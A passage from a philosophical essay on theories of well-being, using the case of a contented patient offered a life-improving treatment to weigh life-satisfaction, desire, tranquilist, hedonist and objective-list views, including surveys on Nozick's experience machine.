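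When a patient learns that her colostomy is permanent, the best life possible *for her* may no longer be one without it. If the top of the ladder now represents a less good life than before, the same life belongs on a higher step. This may partly explain why the permanent patients' scores rose more on the ladder than on the satisfaction scale, relative to the spread of scores on each. It would also mean that two people with equally good lives could give different answers because one has better prospects, even if neither has made a mistake.

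People with illnesses do not seem to give high scores merely because they use the numbers differently, although Loewenstein and Ubel report that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people. To test whether such differences explained patients' ratings, their team asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate those illnesses and 26 other things, including dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If the patients had become more generous with the scale, they would have rated the other items higher too. They did not, and they ranked their own illness as less bad compared with the other items than healthy people did.

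In another test, the team telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic. It told the others only that university researchers were calling people in the area, so they had no reason to think the caller knew about their illness. Both groups reported equally high satisfaction. These tests make it unlikely that patients' cheerful answers come mainly from how they use the scale or from wanting to please their doctors. But the tests cover only a few illnesses, and Riis and colleagues accept that a dialysis patient might call a feeling "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant".

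### Which theory of welfare ordinary judgements fit

These studies are about what people feel and want for themselves. Researchers can also describe someone like Ines and ask other people how well her life is going. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues did this in two experiments with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

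In the first experiment, 1,253 participants each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. They rated how well his life went for him from 1 (not well at all) to 7 (very well). The stories varied his happiness, how far he had the life he wanted, or his success, and were meant to keep the other two the same.

| What the story varied | Low | Neutral | High |
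|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |

All three made a difference, and happiness made the largest, with a gap of 2.8 points between the sad Richard and the happy one. But nearly all of its advantage came from the step between low and neutral. Moving from neutral to high added about 0.9 for happiness, 1.0 for getting what he wanted and 0.8 for success. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that people may see happiness as most important for someone who is miserable, and give more weight to other things once a life is comfortable. If so, the judgements that matter for Ines are those about moving from neutral to high, where happiness has no clear lead.

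In the second experiment, 1,128 people judged stories that set happiness against one of the other goods. In one, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town, enjoys her work and her weekends bowling with friends, and is in a good mood nearly all the time. She has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris, and would still choose that life if she could. In another version she has that life and still wants it, but is unhappy most of the time. Across this and similar stories about other careers, characters who were happy but lacked what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, and those who had what they wanted but were unhappy received 3.71. Happy characters without much success averaged 5.02, and successful but unhappy ones averaged 3.89.

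The happy teacher resembles Ines, since she is content but would rather have another life. Participants thought her life was going well, which is hard to explain if welfare depends mainly on getting what you want. But the comparison favours happiness, because Jenny's life in Paris makes her miserable, whereas nothing suggests that the treatment would make Ines miserable. Participants did not rate a version of Jenny who was happy in Paris. Bronsteen and colleagues also note that they cannot be sure the stories made happiness and the other goods equally strong. Lifelong sadness is arguably a bigger misfortune than being a painter whose work few people admire.

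Earlier experiments by Markus Kneer and Haybron, which Bronsteen and colleagues describe, gave a similar result. Participants read about a man who was cheerful and satisfied because he didn't know that his family and friends despised him. They based their ratings mostly on how he felt, but gave more weight to his family and friends' contempt when judging whether he had a "good life" than when judging whether he was "happy".

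Professional philosophers answer differently, at least when asked about theories. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 53 per cent accepted an objective list theory, 19 per cent a desire theory and 13 per cent hedonism. In answer to a separate question, 77 per cent said they would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. Bronsteen and colleagues consider whether philosophers have different intuitions or have reasoned their way past the ordinary ones. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a philosopher who accepts an objective list that includes pleasure can still agree with most of the participants that the happy ballet teacher is better off than the miserable star.

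## Theories on which a person's own view of her life settles her welfare

The participants in those experiments were judging someone else's life, but some philosophers think that how well a life is going depends on how the person living it sees it. Ines is satisfied with her life, but she also believes that the treated life would be much better, and she may or may not want that life or feel that something is missing without it. Philosophers who think her own view settles her welfare disagree about which of these attitudes count.

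### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

L. W. Sumner argues in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that welfare is *authentic happiness*, meaning that a person's satisfaction with her life counts only if it is informed and autonomous. His example of uninformed satisfaction is someone who is content because she doesn't know that her partner is cheating on her, and would be deeply dissatisfied if she did. She is endorsing a relationship she does not have, so Sumner denies that her life is going well.

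Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, reads Sumner as counting a person as informed if no further information would change how she rates her life, so she needn't know everything. She decides for herself how much the information matters. If the deceived partner learned the truth and still said the relationship had been wonderful, Sumner would accept that it had been good for them.

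Satisfaction is autonomous when the person's standards are her own. Sumner doubts the satisfaction reported by a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife, because indoctrination or exploitation may have lowered their standards. Suppose the partner in the example is faithful but cold, and the contented person's parents repeatedly told them that nobody should expect better. The contented person knows all the facts, but their satisfaction still fails Sumner's test of autonomy.

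Ines's 9 seems authentic, since nobody has deceived or indoctrinated her and she is satisfied even though she knows about the better life. If it is authentic, a follower of Sumner would have to say that the treated life would not be *far* better for her, unless the step from 9 to 10 is unusually large.

However, she may know that the treated life is better without knowing much about what it is like. Suppose the clinic let her spend a week with people who have had the treatment, and her rating fell to 6. Then her 9 was not authentic, because more information would have changed it. A follower of Sumner could answer that only information about her own life counts, and that the week would teach her only about other people's lives. In that case her 9 could still be authentic. If information about other people's lives counts too, her satisfaction is authentic only if it would last after she saw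 the treated life up close.

### Verdicts that come later

Sumner's information condition applies to misery as well as happiness. Petersen imagines a stranger who points a gun at your head, says he will kill you when he reaches ten, counts to ten, and walks away. The gun was a toy, and if you had known that, you would have run off. Your terror rested on a false belief about something that mattered to you, so the condition implies that the terror did not count against your welfare at the time. Petersen finds this unconvincing, since those may have been some of the worst moments of your life.

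Sumner could reply that your own informed verdict is the one that counts, and that almost anyone would still call those seconds dreadful after learning about the toy. That seems right about the gun, but it makes your welfare depend on a verdict you give afterwards, and later verdicts can conflict. Suppose Ines has the treatment at 40 and learns what the better life is like. At 50 she thinks her untreated years were pleasant but did her little good. At 70, with no new facts but different values, she decides that they were good years after all. Petersen asks which verdict has authority when both are informed and autonomous, and points out that Sumner gives no explicit answer. If the latest verdict always has authority, how well off Ines is at 40 depends on opinions she will form at 70.

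Petersen's last objection concerns what we owe to other people. In his example, you have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances. The first would be very happy to see you, because he would wrongly think that you like him. The second knows that you would be coming only to ease your conscience, and would enjoy the visit a little. Sumner holds that happiness must be informed to count as welfare, and that welfare is the only thing that matters morally. Together, these views imply that only the second man's enjoyment gives you a reason to visit. Sumner could avoid this by counting deluded happiness as a lesser kind of welfare. That seems a sensible concession, but welfare would then no longer require information.

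Other critics think that Sumner's conditions rule out too little. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that the way Sumner characterises authenticity leads to an extreme form of subjectivism. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* (2010) concludes that Sumner's arguments, followed through, support a slightly different theory from his own. One source of the problem is that if a man may decide that his wife's affairs make no difference, the information condition disqualifies only the satisfaction that he himself would withdraw.

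### Satisfaction as getting the life one wants

Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory is the same as Parfit's global desire theory. The global theory does not count Parfit's addictive injection as a benefit, because most people who consider their lives as a whole would rather not be addicted. Plant asks how a person could judge how her life is going overall except by comparing it with how she wants it to go overall. If there is no other way, judging her life satisfactory is the same as judging that she has the life she wants.

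Haybron has suggested that desire theories require a person actually to get what she wants, whereas life satisfaction theories require only that she think she has. Plant replies that this does not separate the two kinds of theory. Some desire theories count what a person believes she has, and Sumner's version of life satisfaction requires her beliefs to be true.

Ines is a harder case for Plant, because she probably does not have the life she most wants. If she believes that the treated life would be far better, we would expect her to prefer it as a whole, so a global desire theorist would say that she falls far short of the life she wants. A life satisfaction theorist would cite her rating of 9. The two theories agree only if that rating reflects how close her life comes to the one she wants. If Haybron is right that it reflects only her judgment that her life is good enough, the theories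 can differ widely. Plant's objections to the life satisfaction theory do not depend on this, because they apply to any theory that makes people the authorities on their own welfare.

### Whether changing your mind can change your welfare

Suppose that yesterday you decided that all that matters in your life is having studied some philosophy, which you have. Today you decide that all that matters is being King of England, which you are not. Plant points out that on the life satisfaction theory, your welfare was as high as possible yesterday and is as low as possible today, although only your opinion has changed. Plant calls this *whimsicality*. The theory would also make high welfare very easy to achieve. Ines would not need the clinic, because she could decide that her life was already a 10. Even people who doubt the theory might as well decide that their lives are perfect, in case it is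 true, since deciding takes almost no effort.

A defender could set limits on how people reach their verdicts. Being the authority on your life does not make you the authority on logic, so you could not count your life as going well for contradictory reasons. Sumner's conditions set further limits. But none of these limits would rule out the verdict of an informed man, manipulated by nobody, who decides that his life is going well because Paris is the capital of France. To rule it out, the defender would have to limit which reasons count as good, and then people would no longer be the authorities on their own lives.

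A better defence is to count only sincere verdicts. Ines cannot make herself believe that her life is perfect just by deciding to, and a verdict she doesn't believe is not really hers. Plant replies that someone might sincerely hold the view about Paris. People can also sincerely hold beliefs they wish they didn't have. Plant describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who wants to stop believing that his actions are wrong but cannot. If only sincere verdicts count, his life is going badly because of a belief he would rather be without, and it is hard to see how counting that belief makes him the authority on his own life.

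I do not think these replies are as strong as the original objection.

A subjectivist who accepts that counting grass can be good for Rawls's grass-counter can also accept the case of the man with the view about Paris. The religious man has two conflicting attitudes to his life, so a subjectivist has to choose which one counts, but neither is a whim. A milder worry remains. On these theories, if a persuasive book convinced Ines that her life deserved a 3, and nothing else about her life or moods changed, her welfare would fall by six points. Plant thinks this is backwards, and that we should judge that our lives are going well because they are, just as we should think we are tall because we are tall.

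### Creatures with no opinion of their lives

Plant also objects that the life satisfaction theory leaves out many creatures whose lives can plainly go better or worse. If you set fire to your dog, it suffers terribly, but presumably it has no view about how its life is going as a whole. If welfare consists in having such a view, then burning the dog does not make it worse off, and neither could anything else. The theory has the same implication for infants and some people with cognitive disabilities.

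Sumner holds that sentience is enough for welfare, because a creature that cannot assess its life can still find it agreeable or disagreeable to live. Plant replies that being in pain is an attitude to one part of a life, not a judgement of the whole. Petersen takes Sumner to mean that the conditions of information and autonomy apply only to beings that can meet them, so the dog's pain counts against its welfare directly. The dog is no counterexample on this reading, but Sumner then needs to explain why agony is bad for the dog just because of how it feels, yet bad for Ines only if she judges, when informed, that it is bad.

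Asking how the dog *would* judge its life does not help much, because a dog that could judge its life would be a very different animal. We could just as well ask how Mount Everest would judge its life. A defender could add that pleasure is good for every creature that feels it, whatever the creature thinks. That would account for the dog's welfare, but it implies that some things are good for us whatever our attitudes, which subjectivists deny.

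### What a person would judge to be good for her

Dale Dorsey bases welfare on a person's beliefs about what is good for her instead of her desires, because of people like the recovering addict, who wants a drug but does not value taking it. According to *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism* (Kelley 2021), Dorsey holds that something is good for a person if and only if she would believe that it is good for her, provided that her beliefs about what is good for her were coherent and that she had fully considered what the thing might be like.

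The requirement of full consideration rules out beliefs that rest on misunderstandings. Someone might believe that being a philosopher would be good for her only because she expects it to bring fame and fortune, and she would drop the belief if she knew what the job was like. The coherence requirement resolves conflicts between beliefs. *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (Davies 2023) describes Dorsey's example of a woman who thinks that eating Julia Child's recipes is good for her and that eating French food is bad for her. Child's recipes are French, so the two beliefs conflict, and Dorsey would discard the weaker or more peripheral one. Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders of subjectivism have misunderstood the purpose of such conditions. Kelley explains that Dorsey uses them to find out what a person already values, whereas theories of informed preference appeal to what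 she would value if she knew more.

Ines judges that the treated life would be much better for her. On this theory, if that judgement meets the two conditions, she has a large shortfall in welfare however satisfied she is, and her satisfaction benefits her only if she judges that being satisfied is good for her.

Her judgement that the treated life would be better might not survive a requirement that her beliefs be coherent. Suppose she thinks it would be better because it would give her a deep understanding of the world, but also thinks that understanding things has never done her any good. If she took the first belief from the clinic's brochure and formed the second over many years, making her beliefs coherent would remove the first, and may remove her shortfall too. If her belief that understanding is good for her does survive, there is another odd result. Suppose Ines is an objectivist,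 who thinks that understanding is good for her whatever her attitude to it. Judgement subjectivism implies that she is right that it is good for her but wrong about why, since it is good for her only because she believes it is.

Kelley objects that judgement subjectivism is wrong about people who believe that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Felicity, a philosophy professor, became convinced of this in a graduate seminar. She then had a happy marriage, loving children, many friends and great skill as a pianist, and died painlessly at eighty-five. Mallory reached the same conclusion in another seminar, then spent the rest of her life in a secret prison, where she was tortured daily. Since neither woman believes that anything is good or bad for her, the theory implies that nothing benefited Felicity after her seminar, that torture did not harm Mallory, and that neither woman's later life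 was better for her than the other's.

A defender might doubt that Felicity believes this, given the effort she puts into her friendships and her music. Kelley answers that she could want pleasure for its own sake without believing that it is good for her. Limiting the theory to people who can judge what is good for them, as Dorsey does in reply to Eden Lin's objection about newborn babies, does not help either, because Felicity can make such judgements and has concluded that nothing is good for her. Few people are like Felicity, although on one interpretation the philosopher G. E. Moore was. But Ines could become like her. If she took the seminar and was convinced, the rest of her life would be worth 0 to her with or without the treatment, and her shortfall would drop from 14 to 0 while everything else in her life stayed the same.

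Some subjective theories also run into paradoxes, including a known one that Davies describes for desire theories. Epimenides has just two desires, one of strength 5 for an apple, which he does not get, and one of strength 10 for his life to go badly. If his life goes badly, his stronger desire is satisfied, so his total is −5 + 10 = 5 and his life goes well. If it goes well, that desire is not satisfied, so his total is −5 − 10 = −15 and his life goes badly. Dorsey's theory escapes this paradox because it is incoherent to judge that it would be good for you if your life went badly.

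Davies offers a new paradox that Dorsey's theory does not avoid. Pythagoras has nine of the things he judges to be good for him, and they exactly balance his disappointments. He also judges that it would be good for him to get fewer than ten such things. If he gets fewer than ten, that is itself a tenth thing he judges good, so he has not got fewer than ten. If he does not, he has only nine, which is fewer than ten. His judgement is coherent, since with only eight of the others he would have nine in total. Davies concludes that subjectivists must either add a further condition or explain why such paradoxes are not a serious problem. Ines has no attitudes of this kind, so the paradoxes do not affect her case.

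### Having nothing left to crave

An older tradition identifies being well off with being untroubled. Epicurus thought the goal of a happy life was an undisturbed soul and the highest pleasure was freedom from pain. Scholars disagree about whether active pleasures, such as joy, add anything once the pain has gone. Knutsson quotes one reading on which they are worth having even when they relieve no pain, but never if they mean giving up freedom from pain. Breyer (2015), in *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology*, argues that, at least in Pāli Buddhism, the only thing good in itself is the end of suffering.

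In 1998 the philosopher Christoph Fehige defended a similar view about preferences, which he called *antifrustrationism*. *Antifrustrationism*, a short guide to the debate from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, summarises it as the view that a frustrated preference is bad but a satisfied preference is no better than no preference. On this view, Parfit's injection would do you no good, because the drug only satisfies the craving that the injection created. Ines's contentment does not rule out a shortfall, because if she prefers the treated life, she has a frustrated preference even if it never bothers her. She could remove the frustration equally well by having the treatment or by ceasing to prefer the treated life.

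In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) holds that a person's welfare depends only on what she consciously feels. A moment is as good for her as it can be if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for one's present experience to be different, as with thirst, boredom or an uncomfortable shoe, and stronger cravings are worse. Gloor distinguishes cravings from preferences, which we have even when we are asleep, and from desires that come from reflection, such as wanting a university degree. Pleasure is useful because it removes cravings, but calm absorption in a task does this just as well. If a conversation with a colleague takes your mind off your longing to be at the beach, missing the beach is no longer a problem for you.

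In one of Gloor's examples, you are lying in bed at three in the morning, warm and half-asleep, when you learn that the most intense pleasure of your life is available nearby. You would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it, it would last two hours, and you would not remember it the next day. You might go because you have decided that you want great pleasures in your life, but Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed. Similarly, Ines can decide on reflection that she would choose the treated life and still feel no need for it now.

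If she had no cravings, then on this view the treatment could not make her better off, whatever it offered. Her rating of 9 does not show that she has none, because a satisfied person can still have headaches and worries. The treatment might help by removing these, but it could make her much better off only if cravings now spoil much of her life. If thinking about the treatment made her restless, that would itself make her worse off.

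Critics object that joy seems to count for something too. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues this about creating people, holding that if someone's suffering can be a reason against a world that contains her, her flourishing can equally be a reason for one. St. Jules (2019), in *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, holds instead that an interest gives us a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it, so we do no good by creating an interest and then satisfying it. The same disagreement arises within a single life. If the treatment would give Ines new delights that she does not miss now, the critic thinks she would gain something, and the defender thinks she would only exchange one untroubled life for another.

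Gloor defends tranquilism by looking at each experience from the inside. Someone fully absorbed in eating potatoes lacks nothing, even if pizza would have given her more pleasure. The potatoes seem second-best only to someone comparing the two meals. This is harder to say about holding your newborn child for the first time. Gloor replies that such moments matter largely because of their place in a life, and that the same feeling would lose much of its appeal if someone produced it in you with false memories. Tranquilism is only about the value of experiences, so any value in achieving our goals is a separate matter.

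Accepting this reply means conceding a good deal about Ines. If achieving her goals makes her life better for her, freedom from craving is not all there is to her welfare, and the treated life could be much better for her. If achieving them does not make her life better, she would be better off in dreamless sleep than in a life with occasional headaches, since Gloor's view extends naturally to ranking unconsciousness among the best states. Gloor accepts that tranquilism gives counterintuitive results where people's goals play a large role, and suggests it is most useful for questions about whether to create new people. Ines's question is not one of those, because she already exists and has goals.

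## Arguments that a satisfied life can still lack what is good

If welfare were only a matter of being untroubled, a contented oyster could be as well off as any human being. Many philosophers reject that conclusion and have tried to explain what a contented creature might lack. If they are right, the treatment could make Ines's life much better for her even if it left her no more satisfied than she is now.

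### Mill's satisfied fool

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. He thought that anyone who considers the fool happier confuses happiness with content. A being with few capacities for enjoyment can easily satisfy them all, while a being with greater capacities will always find its happiness imperfect but can still be happier. If Mill is right, Ines might rate her life 9 because she has modest capacities and has nearly satisfied them.

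Mill bases his claim that Socrates has the better life on the preferences of people who know both sides. If nearly everyone who has experienced two pleasures prefers one of them, and not out of a sense of duty, he considers that one more valuable. If they would keep it despite "a greater amount of discontent", and would not swap it for any quantity of the other, he considers it better in quality. Mill thinks the fool disagrees with Socrates only because the fool has never known Socrates's pleasures.

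But Socrates has never been a fool. He has enjoyed food, wine and sleep, but with the tastes of a philosopher, who might be bored by an afternoon that the fool would love. Someone who had been a fool and then grown wise would have to rely on memory, and the disagreement between current and former colostomy patients shows how unreliable memory can be. Ines would face the same difficulty if she asked people who had had the treatment. If they all preferred their new lives, that would be some evidence that those lives were better, but a treatment that only made people pleased with themselves would produce the same answers.

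Mill's test also does little to support objectivism. Mill was a hedonist replying to the charge that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, sets out the usual dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, intensity and duration already account for the difference. If they are better for some other reason, such as being noble, then something besides pleasure makes life better and Mill has given up hedonism. A desire theorist could add that the higher pleasures are better for people only because informed people prefer them.

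Mill's contrast between happiness and content does not depend on which theory of welfare is correct. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objectivist can all say that Mill's fool is satisfied but would have gained a great deal from a different life.

### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp also illustrates the charge against hedonism with a story. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. Or you can be an oyster, who will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. Nobody has wanted the oyster's life, so the angel offers to make it as long as you like.

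On the simplest version of hedonism, you should choose the oyster's life over Haydn's if it is long enough. If each year of Haydn's life is worth 80 and each year of the oyster's is worth 1, Haydn's 77 years are worth 77 × 80, or 6,160, and the oyster's life is worth more once it lasts longer than 6,160 years.

Crisp, who defends hedonism, replies that how much we enjoy something depends on more than length and intensity. A woman who has drunk a glass of ice-cold lemonade and read *Pride and Prejudice* may say that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing the novel, because she enjoyed its wit, its prose and its characters. The hedonist can accept her ranking and still hold that only her enjoyment is good for her, since the wit benefits her by making the book so enjoyable.

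Crisp then supposes that the angel offers to change your desires, so that you would want the oyster's pleasures far more than Haydn's throughout the oyster's life. He accepts that a hedonist must now say that the oyster's life would be better for you. This conclusion may seem wrong, he suggests, only because we are judging it by our present preference for a life like Haydn's, or because we value creativity apart from anyone's enjoyment of it.

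Objectivists can say more simply that the changed soul would have lost nearly everything worth having. But most of them also count pleasure as a good, so if every year of mild pleasure adds the same amount, a long enough oyster life is still better than Haydn's. They could say that mild pleasure adds up only to a limited total, or that no amount of it outweighs great achievement, but a hedonist can make similar claims about lemonade and novels. The original story is therefore an objection to simple addition, whichever theory uses it. The version with changed desires is a stronger objection to hedonism, and it is also a problem for desire theorists.

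### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that would give you any experience you wanted. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. In a 1989 version, you would plug in for the rest of your life and forget that you had done so. Other people could plug in too, so you would not need to stay unplugged to help them. Nozick thought most of us would refuse because we want to actually do things, be a certain kind of person, and be in touch with a reality that people did not make.

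Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out what they consider the best version of the argument against hedonism. In outline, it runs:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Most reasonable people would still prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
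4. The best explanation of that is that living in reality is good for people in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing is good for people in itself except how their lives feel.
6. So it is rational to believe that hedonism is false.

The argument threatens every theory that makes welfare depend only on states of mind, including tranquilism. It also threatens the simple life satisfaction theory, since someone in the machine could sincerely rate her life 10. Sumner's version is less vulnerable, because most people would presumably withdraw that rating if they learned about the tank.

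According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine can be a problem even for standard desire theory, because some people want to plug in and the theory implies that their lives would go better if they did. The theory is usually thought to avoid the problem because most people want real friends, and the machine provides only the experience of having them. An objectivist who counts contact with reality as a basic good can say that people who want to plug in would lose something too.

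A desire theorist can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, holding that reality is good only for those who want it. So the argument could refute hedonism without establishing objectivism.

Crisp begins his defence of hedonism with the strongest form of the intuition that a satisfied life can lack what is good. One woman writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves her friends, and enjoys all of it. Another spends her life from birth in a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences. Hedonism implies that the two women are equally well off, and Crisp agrees that most of us recoil from this conclusion.

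Crisp suggests that we value achievement and understanding partly because pursuing them is a good way to enjoy life, while people who aim directly at pleasure tend to find less of it. Early human groups probably rewarded achievement with food and status, so people could have come to value it even if it did them no good in itself. Crisp imagines a third woman who achieves as much as the first but takes no pleasure in any of it, and doubts that her life is of any value to her. But that suggests only that enjoyment is necessary for a good life, so the first woman could still be better off than the second.

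### What surveys about the machine found

Nozick's argument depends on what people would prefer and why, and researchers have tested both. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice by asking undergraduates whether they would want to be unplugged if they learned that their whole lives had been a simulation. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that some were told nothing about their real lives, while others were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail or millionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had 24 students. De Brigard concluded that people tend to favour the life they already have, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) also points to people's dislike of risk.

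The reversed question does not remove the attachment to the status quo, since the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to reduce this attachment in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). One group of 79 students considered Nozick's scenario, and another group of 82 considered the case of a stranger named Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences, and the other half in reality. He must now choose one permanently, and the second group said which would be best for him.

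Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people who valued reality might still choose the machine for Boris because it offered him so much more pleasure. Rowland therefore gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally long and happy.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that improves how life feels without changing how people perceive the world. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked 140 people in the United States whether they should accept a place in an experience machine. Another 101 people answered the same question after reading that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

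| Who asked | What people considered | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's scenario | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A short version of Nozick's scenario | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | A pill instead of a machine | 53% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, real life unknown | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already in the machine, really a millionaire | 50% |
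| Weijers | Boris, with far more pleasure in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal pleasure in both lives | 10% |
| Weijers | A revised scenario, choosing for oneself | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, with family and friends in machines | 68% |

Attachment to the status quo explains some of the refusals, but probably not most of them. Weijers attributes 16 points of the roughly 40-point difference between Nozick's scenario and the first Boris case to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to making both lives equally familiar to the stranger. Since 84 per cent refused in Nozick's scenario, attachment explains about a seventh of the refusals, or two-sevenths if people choose differently for strangers only because they have no attachment to a stranger's life. These are rough estimates, since they compare different groups of people.

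Other refusals came from people who ignored the instructions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34 per cent of those who refused in Weijers's study rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Some defenders of Nozick's argument reply that expert philosophers are immune to the biases that affect other people, but Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against this. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers either rejected part of the scenario or added to it, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

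Even so, 45 per cent of Weijers's students thought that Boris should give up a far more enjoyable life to live in reality. If only enjoyment is good for people, they were all wrong about what was best for him. Some may have been responding to remaining biases, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

Love also seems to matter a great deal. Acceptance rose from 42 to 68 per cent when family and friends were already in machines, so that staying out would no longer keep people close to them. Much of what people want from reality may be contact with the people in it. That supports an objectivist who lists friendship as a good more than one who lists reality, although a desire theorist can explain the result just as well.

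In the equal-pleasure version, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Weijers and Nicholls call an extra like this a *freebie*. Anyone who is not completely certain that only feelings matter should choose the life that also has reality, because doing so gives up no pleasure. We can therefore learn little from the result about how much reality matters. It is still some evidence that people think reality matters, because most of Rowland's participants gave this as their reason, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

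The pill is closer to most treatments a clinic might offer Ines, because it would not cut her off from her friends or deceive her about the world. Nearly half of Hindriks and Douven's participants rejected it, which suggests that many people also want their feelings to fit their circumstances. It is less clear that fitting feelings would be better for them.

### Newborn babies

While Nozick argues against theories on which only feelings count, Eden Lin argues against theories on which feelings do not count enough. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, Lin calls a theory *sophisticated* if a person can be well off only by using fairly advanced mental abilities, such as judging her life or holding values. Sumner's and Dorsey's theories are both sophisticated. Such theories leave out newborn babies and the burning dog, and defenders such as Dorsey respond by limiting the theories to people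 who have these abilities. Lin argues that the theories fail even with this limit.

Suppose a baby has a great deal of pleasure and hardly any pain, so that his welfare is 85 on the scale used for Ines. As he grows, his pleasures and pains stay the same. One day he becomes able to value things, but for a while he values nothing. If a sophisticated theory becomes true of him that day, nothing is good for him any more, and his welfare falls from 85 to 0 at best, even though he has only gained an ability. Lin finds this implausible and concludes that such a theory never becomes true of him, or of us.

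In *Welfare Subjectivism, Sophistication, and Procedural Perfectionism*, Ishida (2024) replies that every creature's welfare depends on the most sophisticated kind of favourable attitude it is capable of. This might be pleasure for a newborn and informed satisfaction with life as a whole for a typical adult. On the strict version of this view, pleasure does not count towards an adult's welfare, and the growing child's welfare still collapses. Ishida also considers milder versions on which simpler attitudes keep some of their importance. If the child's pleasures kept half their weight, his welfare would still drop steeply, from 85 to 42.5, even though he had lost nothing.

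*In defence of welfare subjectivism*, a draft paper, proposes that welfare depends on people's judgements if they can make them and on their desires if they can't. This view also needs to explain why a child's welfare wouldn't suddenly collapse when he moves from one group to the other. Perhaps a defender should question whether the move is sudden. Children presumably become able to value things by starting to value a few of them, so the ability and the new attitudes would develop together gradually. That makes a sudden collapse less likely, but it is still odd that a child's pleasures should matter less to his welfare as he grows cleverer.

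This argument does not apply to hedonism or a simple desire theory, since babies can feel pleasure and want things. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), Lin argues against nearly every version of subjectivism based on what it implies about newborns. Richard Kraut, whom Heathwood discusses, points out that it is good for a baby to begin learning a language even though she has no desire to. A desire theorist can answer that language is good for her derivatively, because it will help her get many things she will want later.

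The case of newborns is much better evidence against treating a person's judgment of her life as the whole of her welfare than it is for objectivism. If Lin is right, Ines's pleasures and pains count directly toward her welfare, whatever number she gives in the survey.

### Whether we want things because they are good

Objectivists also argue that the goodness of some things would explain why it makes sense to want them. Most people want friendship, knowledge and love for their own sake, and these desires seem reasonable. If wanting these things were what made them good, it would be harder to see why some desires seem more sensible than others. Heathwood (2014), in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, accepts that their goodness would explain why wanting them makes sense, but rejects objectivism for other reasons.

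Rawls's grass-counter is the best-known example of a desire that doesn't seem sensible. He earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but only counting blades of grass gives him pleasure. Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for this man. An objectivist can say that the man lacks achievement, friendship and adventure, however much he enjoys counting.

Heathwood agrees that something is wrong with this person's life, but thinks it lacks meaning. A life can be nearly meaningless and still be good for the person living it, just as Korva's meat-eating life could be good for her but morally worse. Heathwood takes the same view of the serial killer Ted Bundy. Assuming Bundy enjoyed his crimes and felt no guilt, Heathwood thinks he benefited from them until the police caught him, and that this is part of what makes the case so sickening.

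We can try to separate welfare from meaning by imagining a pill that would make the grass-counter love mathematics exactly as much as he now loves counting. He would be no happier, but many people would think he was better off. Yet this is another case in which he gives up nothing, and people may still be responding to the extra meaning. The grass-counter case shows that subjectivism has a surprising implication, but it doesn't settle whether the implication is false.

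Subjectivists can point to cases in which liking something is clearly what makes it good for a person. Ina loves bitter beer and Lulu prefers lager. It would be silly to say that one beer is objectively tastier, so each woman's beer is good for her because she likes it. An objectivist can accept this, since objectivism requires only that some goods do not depend on our attitudes.

Heathwood therefore also tests friendship and freedom. Ira is a happy autistic man who would rather hike, follow baseball and listen to music alone. In his twenties he kept up some friendships because people had told him he should, but he never enjoyed them and they never got him anything else he wanted. Charlie moves to a state with higher speed limits to have more freedom, then finds he never wants to drive faster. Heathwood judges that neither man benefited.

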